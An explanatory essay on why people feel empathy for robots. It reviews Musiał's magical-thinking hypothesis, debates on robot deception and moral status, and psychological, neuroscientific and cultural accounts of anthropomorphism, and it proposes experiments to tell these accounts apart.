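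The neutrality is not complete. By accusing rational thought of exploiting others and defending magical thinking against it, Musiał gives enthusiasts an argument, even though someone could value magical thinking and still not want to marry a robot. Musiał sounded more worried when speaking to the press. In *RoboLove*, an article for the Polish press agency's science service, Zdziebłowski reports a warning that a world with robot rights and human-robot marriages may be closer than people think. "Warns" is the reporter's word, and the words quoted from Musiał are milder: "it is worth considering whether it is the world we want". That fits the end of the book quite well. Musiał doesn't say in either place that people should reject such a world, but evidently doesn't think they should enter it without considering whether they want it.

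Whether or not magical thinking is respectable, someone who animates a robot is open to influence by whoever controls it, and that is a reason for caution. A company could, for example, make a robot whimper when its owner's subscription runs out. Subbotsky lists advertising and political influence among the practical uses of magical beliefs. In a study from his laboratory, adults watched television commercials with and without magical effects. They remembered both kinds equally well at first, but after two weeks they remembered the magical ones better. This isn't direct evidence about robots, or even about whether people bought more, but it suggests that a seller can profit from magic without persuading anyone that magic is real.

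Users' magical thinking is therefore separate from designers' use of illusion. An engineer who makes a toy dinosaur whimper no more believes in magic than a conjurer does, and the bomb-disposal operators named robots that nobody had designed to be lovable. Excusing the users does not excuse the designers. It may even make the designers' conduct look worse, because it means ordinary, sensible adults can fall for the illusion.

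*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which people know that a machine is not alive but still hesitate to hurt it or begin to care for it. People are often unaware of the effect such machines have on them, so they don't always suspend their disbelief willingly. This description fits the Geneva workshop and would mean that the toy's makers were partly to blame. But critics disagree about whether a robot's display of emotion deceives anyone. According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, some researchers fear that such displays leave users vulnerable to manipulation or gradually dull their response to human social cues. Others see no deception if the robot displays its emotions consistently and in suitable contexts, and if its design gives people the right expectations of what it can do.

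### Deception and moral status in the later papers

Musiał entered this dispute in 2023. In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher had distinguished three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, or hide one that it has. The second kind, which Danaher calls superficial state deception, is the one that matters for a whimpering toy. He holds that a robot's behaviour is enough to decide whether it deceives anyone in this way. If a robot shows affection but does few of the other things that affectionate people do, its display is, in his view, incomplete, and people should not accept it as genuine.

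Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, replies with a story about three people, A, B and C. B behaves lovingly towards A in every way but refuses to marry, so A concludes that B's love isn't genuine. They separate, and B behaves in exactly the same way towards C, who doesn't doubt B's love. In another version, B marries A and becomes much less attentive, yet A now believes in B's love. The behaviour cannot settle whether B's love is genuine, because A and C need to interpret it before they know which parts count.

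Musiał therefore proposes comparing the best explanations of behaviour instead of the behaviour alone, and allows any relevant evidence, including the designer's intentions, the robot's construction and the user's experience. Pleo is not Musiał's example, but under this proposal it would matter that the manufacturer gave the toy a whimper to make it appealing. Most people would then conclude that the whimper does not express real pain. But Musiał leaves room for other interpretations and argues that people must ask for "good" criteria of genuineness as well as "true" ones. On this view, facts about the machine are not enough to settle whether its owner is under an illusion. The paper does not explain how to choose between rival interpretations, and without a way to do so, an owner could defend almost any attachment as one interpretation among others.

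The 2024 article takes up that problem in connection with moral status, which a robot has if people owe it something for its own sake. Danaher thinks a robot deserves moral status if it behaves roughly as beings with moral status do. Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend the relational turn, the view that moral status depends on how people relate to a robot and experience it. Musiał argues that the relational turn makes magical thinking legitimate again. On this view, there is no hidden reality behind experience, so a robot changes when people's experience of it changes, much as things transform in myths. The relational turn also treats emotion and action as sources of knowledge alongside the intellect, and accepts the experience of robots as living beings without correcting it.

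Musiał does not say whether this is a good thing, and he declines to decide which theory is right. But in a footnote to the article, he raises the problem of relativism. Experiences of robots differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's experience can change from day to day. If all these experiences are equally authentic, and people can check them only against other experiences, it is hard to see how anyone could reach a shared and reasonably stable answer about what a robot is owed. For example, an owner who loves her robot dog on Monday and finds it tiresome on Friday would have given it moral status and then withdrawn it.

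## How the argument relates to research on anthropomorphism, from 2021

In 2022 Musiał returned to the contrast between brain and culture that had opened the 2016 paper. He and Joanna Malinowska, a colleague at his university whose definition of empathy appeared above, published *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots* in the Journal of Future Robot Life. They classify explanations by method, calling those that rely on the methods of the natural sciences naturalist and the cultural ones antinaturalist. The labels are their own, and most of the researchers they discuss don't use them.

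### Origin and frequency

Musiał and Malinowska take neither side, because they attribute the origin of the tendency to biology and its frequency in different groups to culture. In a roughly similar way, biology explains why humans can speak, and history explains why Brazilians speak Portuguese.

According to the article, cultural accounts, including Musiał's, cannot explain how the mental mechanisms behind animation arose. Magical thinking is a particularly clear example, since very young children already think this way and so probably don't learn it from culture. This is a considerable concession from Musiał, who in 2016 had presented magical thinking as a cultural factor. By 2022, his position was that magical thinking itself probably needed a biological explanation, and that culture needed to explain only why Western people now think this way more often.

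Zlotowski and colleagues describe a naturalist theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and others, in which three things make people anthropomorphise more: knowledge about human beings that comes easily to mind, a need to understand and predict what is going on, and a need for company. The last two vary from person to person and from week to week, so the theory explains why some people animate machines more than others do, as well as where the tendency comes from.

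Epley's theory is close to Musiał's idea that magical thinking answers a lack of understanding, security and meaning. Both would apply to someone who can't work out why a robot has stopped, or who has nobody to talk to. But Epley's theory doesn't depend on an account of modernity. If it is right, lonely people in the twelfth century should have been as ready to see a mind in a thing as lonely people are now.

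### What sets anthropomorphism off

Researchers have not agreed on what anthropomorphism is. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review that found seven different definitions across 57 studies from 2000 to 2020. The paper also proposes that researchers separate anthropomorphism, which users do, from "anthropomimesis", in which designers build humanlike features into a machine. If people pity a robot with a face more than one without, the result reflects both the design and the users' anthropomorphism.

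The evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a bush for a bear wastes only a moment, while the opposite mistake can be fatal, so it is safer to see too many animals than too few. On this view, feeling for a robot is a harmless false alarm. Malinowska gives the example that some people feel sad about a cardboard box in the rubbish because its handles look like a face.

Movement that an object makes by itself and a humanlike or animal-like body are supposed to set off the alarm most reliably. The evidence on movement is weaker than it looks. On this point, *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots* mentions research on the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the Hexbug and the military PackBot. But in the mallet experiment with the Hexbug, whether the robot moved made no significant difference overall, and the soldiers who grew fond of the PackBot were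 steering it themselves.

### Airenti: a partner in a dialogue

The developmental psychologist Gabriella Airenti, in *The Cognitive Bases of Anthropomorphism*, doubts that an object's features explain much about why people anthropomorphise it. Children bring pebbles and blocks of wood to life as easily as dolls, and adults plead with cars. She thinks people anthropomorphise a thing when they treat it as a partner in a dialogue. They then credit it with wishes and beliefs automatically, because their only way of understanding a partner is the one they use for human beings.

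The capacity appears very early. In one experiment she cites, one-year-olds watched a small dot travel around an obstacle to reach a larger dot. They were puzzled when the small dot still took the detour after the obstacle had gone, as if it had a goal and was pursuing it in a silly way. In another, babies of six and ten months saw one wooden block push a second up a slope and a third push it down, and they preferred the helper.

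Airenti argues that interaction brings this capacity into play. Eighteen-month-olds were more likely to follow a humanoid robot's gaze if they had first seen it communicate with an adult. Neither its humanlike looks nor its ability to move by itself was enough to produce the effect. Her example for adults is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to play a psychotherapist. It asked simple questions or repeated the user's last words as a prompt. The users worked in Weizenbaum's laboratory and knew exactly what it was, yet they discussed their problems with it seriously and at length.

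Airenti partly supports Musiał. She too thinks that people must treat a robot as a possible partner before they can empathise with it, and that they can do this without believing that it has a mind. But she rejects the inference that this involves magical thinking. She writes that people scold their cars, but nobody would seriously describe a car as having bad intentions. Doing so would be animist thinking, which she sees no reason to expect towards robots.

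Airenti also weakens the comparison with children. Piaget thought that children treat things as alive because they confuse the mental with the physical. Airenti replies that later experiments found children able to tell reality from pretence by the age of three. She also cites the psychologist Karl Bühler's observation that a child can throw into the fire a piece of wood that was a beloved baby a moment earlier. If children aren't confused when they animate things, an adult who resembles them need not be confused either. But Bühler's example also fits Musiał's idea of syncretism, since the child treats the wood as a baby and then as firewood without ever having to choose between the two.

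Some of the evidence goes against Airenti. In the MIT study of Cog, children who were convinced the robot was alive explained away its failures, saying for instance it wasn't moving because it was tired. They were defending an opinion about Cog, not just speaking to it in a certain way.

Her view of emotional robots also fits Pleo badly. She argues that people like to supply a machine's feelings themselves, and that a robot which displays feelings will seem fake or frighten them. She cites experiments by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, in which people found a robot unnerving when they had only read that it could feel, but accepted one that could plan and act. Yet Pleo whimpers, and people still protect it. The people in Geneva had at least played with their Pleos first, whereas the viewers who pitied Pleo on video had only watched a man handle it. Watching was also enough for the infants in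 the gaze experiment.

### In the scanner

Those videos came from an experiment with 40 people at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The same group then ran a study that included a human victim for comparison. In *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to scan 14 people as they watched a human, a robot and an inanimate object being treated affectionately or violently. The robot was again Pleo, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*. In the affectionate videos, someone petted, tickled and fed it, while the human got a massage.

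Violence towards the robot and violence towards the human produced similar patterns of activity in the limbic structures. The response to the human victim was stronger, however, so the phrase "comparable to empathy towards human beings" in Musiał's project description is accurate about the kind of response but overstates its degree. The sample was also small, at fourteen people, and limbic structures are active in many emotions, including disgust at the man doing the hitting.

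Malinowska also compares robots with ordinary objects. In other experiments, people who watched needles going into human beings showed activity in their mirror systems, brain systems that respond both when a person feels something and when she sees someone else feel it. They showed no such activity when the needles went into tomatoes. Malinowska concludes that the brain responds to robots more as it does to people than as it does to tomatoes. This conclusion seems fair, but it relies on comparing results from separate experiments.

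None of this counts against Musiał's argument, because the limbic system of a person who thinks magically about Pleo would presumably respond in the same way. A scan can show that watching a robot suffer moves people, but not whether the cause is magical thinking, pretence or reflex.

### Robots as insiders and outsiders

An explanation of why people pity robots should also allow for the fact that people kick them. Malinowska thinks empathy with a robot depends most on whether people count it as one of their own group. People empathise less with members of unfamiliar groups, whom they also find hard to tell apart, but the gap narrows when they learn an outsider's name and history. On her reading, the story of Frank, the toy insect with a favourite colour, made people see it as an individual. In a German study, participants treated a robot with a German name more positively than one with a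 foreign name, and saw it as more human. After an hour of play, a Pleo becomes something like a family pet, but a robot patrolling a shopping centre remains a stranger, and people distrust strangers and are sometimes violent towards them.

Motivation also affects empathy. People who are determined not to behave in a racist way empathise with other ethnic groups about as much as with their own. Malinowska suspects that similar attitudes affect how people treat robots, but the research she cites concerns relations between humans. So does an experiment on charity that she describes, in which people who strongly wished to help someone gave money even after learning that it would do no good. Only those with a weaker wish took the information into account. If people respond to robots in the same way, this would explain why the woman with the batteries could know that Pleo felt nothing and still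 act. Her strong feelings would have led her to disregard what she knew, and her thinking need not have been magical.

Group membership is a problem for Musiał because it can explain why people name one living thing and kick another. Magical thinking might explain why a robot seems alive, but it doesn't explain this difference in treatment. However, as Musiał and Malinowska point out, group membership is also where naturalist research most needs help from the study of culture. A psychologist can measure how much a person's wish not to be xenophobic changes her empathy, but explaining why she has that wish requires looking at the values she grew up with.

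### Japan, Mexico and the army

Japan is the standard example for a cultural explanation, and scholars have coined the term "techno-animism" for the extension of Shinto's belief in spirits to machines. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations for why people consider robots* draws on two books about Japanese robots, by Yuji Sone and Jennifer Robertson, for two further causes. Japanese comics and animated films tend to show robots as friends, whereas Western films more often show them as enemies. The Japanese state has also treated technology as a matter of national pride, and its "Innovation 25" plan called for care robots, rather than immigrant care workers, to look after an ageing population.

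Malinowska cites research in which Japanese children were more inclined than North American children to count objects as animate, including objects that are hard to classify. She attributes this partly to Shinto, but its influence is hard to separate from that of comics and robots, because Japanese children grow up with all three and the comics borrow from Shinto. Łukasik and Gut note in *From robots to chatbots* that robots such as AIBO and Lovot have become part of daily routines in Japan, including shared rituals. Familiarity alone might therefore produce some of the warmth towards robots.

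Musiał and Malinowska criticise a 2005 survey in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants about robots and presented the results as cultural differences. Most of the participants were university students, and the Chinese group was living in the Netherlands. The Americans were the least negative about robots, which Bartneck and colleagues tentatively attributed to Americans being used to technology and easygoing with new people. The Mexicans were the most negative, which surprised the researchers because Mexico borders the United States.

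The criticism of the survey is that nationality isn't the same as culture, that emigrants and students don't represent a nation, and that Mexicans may have had good economic or historical reasons for their answers, such as a fear of losing their jobs to machines. These points are fair, though the fear of losing jobs is as much a guess as the idea that Americans are easygoing. The Japanese were also not the most favourable group, which fits poorly with the Shinto explanation. Even so, the survey measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to whether people see robots as alive, since a person can like robots because they are useful tools or dislike them because they seem alive.

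Julie Carpenter's explanation of soldiers' attachment to their robots concerns a much smaller culture. She borrows the idea of "mythopoetic thought" from Henri Frankfort and Henriette Groenewegen-Frankfort, who used it in 1946 to describe how ancient peoples saw the world. Mythopoetic thought is concrete and treats things as persons, unlike modern rational thought, which is abstract and impersonal. Musiał and Malinowska consider it a variety of magical thinking. Carpenter thinks science fiction encourages mythopoetic thought throughout the West, and that war encourages it further because soldiers live far from family and friends and under a constant risk of death.

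This is the most useful of the cultural accounts in one respect, because it specifies conditions that a researcher can find and measure. On this account, bomb-disposal crews on a long deployment should be more inclined to treat their robots as alive than crews who use the same model on a training ground at home. But Epley's theory leads to the same expectation, because soldiers far from home lack company and soldiers under fire badly need to predict what will happen next.

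### Telling the accounts apart

The table lists what one would expect under each explanation. These expectations are a reconstruction, except for the triggers and needs that the researchers name themselves.

| Explanation | What should make people animate a robot more | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved detection of living things | Lifelike movement, or a body like a person's or an animal's | Movement and looks make little difference |
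| Need for company or control | Loneliness, or a machine that behaves unpredictably | Lonely people animate robots no more than others do |
| Partnership in a dialogue | Give and take with the robot, whatever it looks like | People animate it as much without any interaction |
| Animist tradition | An upbringing in a religion such as Shinto | Religion makes no difference among people who know robots equally well |
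| Re-enchantment | A life with little room for anything but calculation | People in such lives animate robots no more than others do |

Several of these could be true together, and the first barely conflicts with the last two if the division between origin and frequency is right. The sharpest conflict is between re-enchantment and the need for company or control. To separate them, a researcher would have to compare two groups who are equally lonely and baffled by their machines but differ in how much their lives are organized around calculation. If both groups treated a robot the same way, Musiał's history of the modern West would add nothing to the psychological explanation.

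Airenti's account would be easier to test. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019) describes a suitable design. Twenty-six people took a social robot home for a week, and were scanned before and after that week while they watched a human and a robot react with pain or pleasure to electrical stimulation. A researcher could have half the participants talk and play with the robot while the other half kept it on a shelf, switched on and moving. If the dialogue matters, only the first group's responses should change. Chatbots allow a similar comparison because they converse without a body, but Łukasik and Gut find that research comparing different forms of artificial agent is still limited.

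Researchers would need to test magical thinking separately. They could use Subbotsky's box and spell to identify adults who are prone to it, then ask the same adults to hit a Pleo robot with a hammer. Musiał's hypothesis implies that those who pull their hands away from the spell should also be slower to strike. This result would still be ambiguous unless the researchers also measured empathic concern and the ordinary tendency to anthropomorphise. If those two measures predicted the hesitation just as well without the spell test, magical thinking would be another name for something psychologists already study.

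Researchers would also have to ask people what they believe, which they seldom do. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, traces this partly to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. On one reading of Dennett, the prediction is the same whether or not they think those beliefs and desires are real. Two people may both say that a vacuum cleaner "wants" to get back to its charger, one literally and the other as shorthand, and both will know where to look for it. A questionnaire that records only the word "wants" would count their answers as the same. Musiał's hypothesis is about a third kind of person, who hasn't considered whether the vacuum cleaner really wants anything.
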